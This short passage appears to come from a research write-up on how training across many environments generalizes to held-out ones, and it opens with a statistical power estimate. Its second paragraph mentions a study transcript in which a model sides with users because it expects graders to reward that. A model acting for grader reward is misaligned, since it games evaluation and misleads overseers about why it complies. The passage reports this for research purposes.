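Fifty held-out environments would probably be enough to detect a moderate effect. Suppose the gain from training in 1,000 environments instead of 10 varies between held-out environments with a standard deviation of 30 points. The standard error of the average gain would be $30/\sqrt{50}$, or about 4 points. A gain of two points per doubling of training environments would total about 13 points, which should be detectable if it also appears in repeated training runs.

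The conflict version would be the hardest to interpret, because a model can follow the request for the wrong reason. In one of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts, a model sides with the users because it thinks the graders will reward that.
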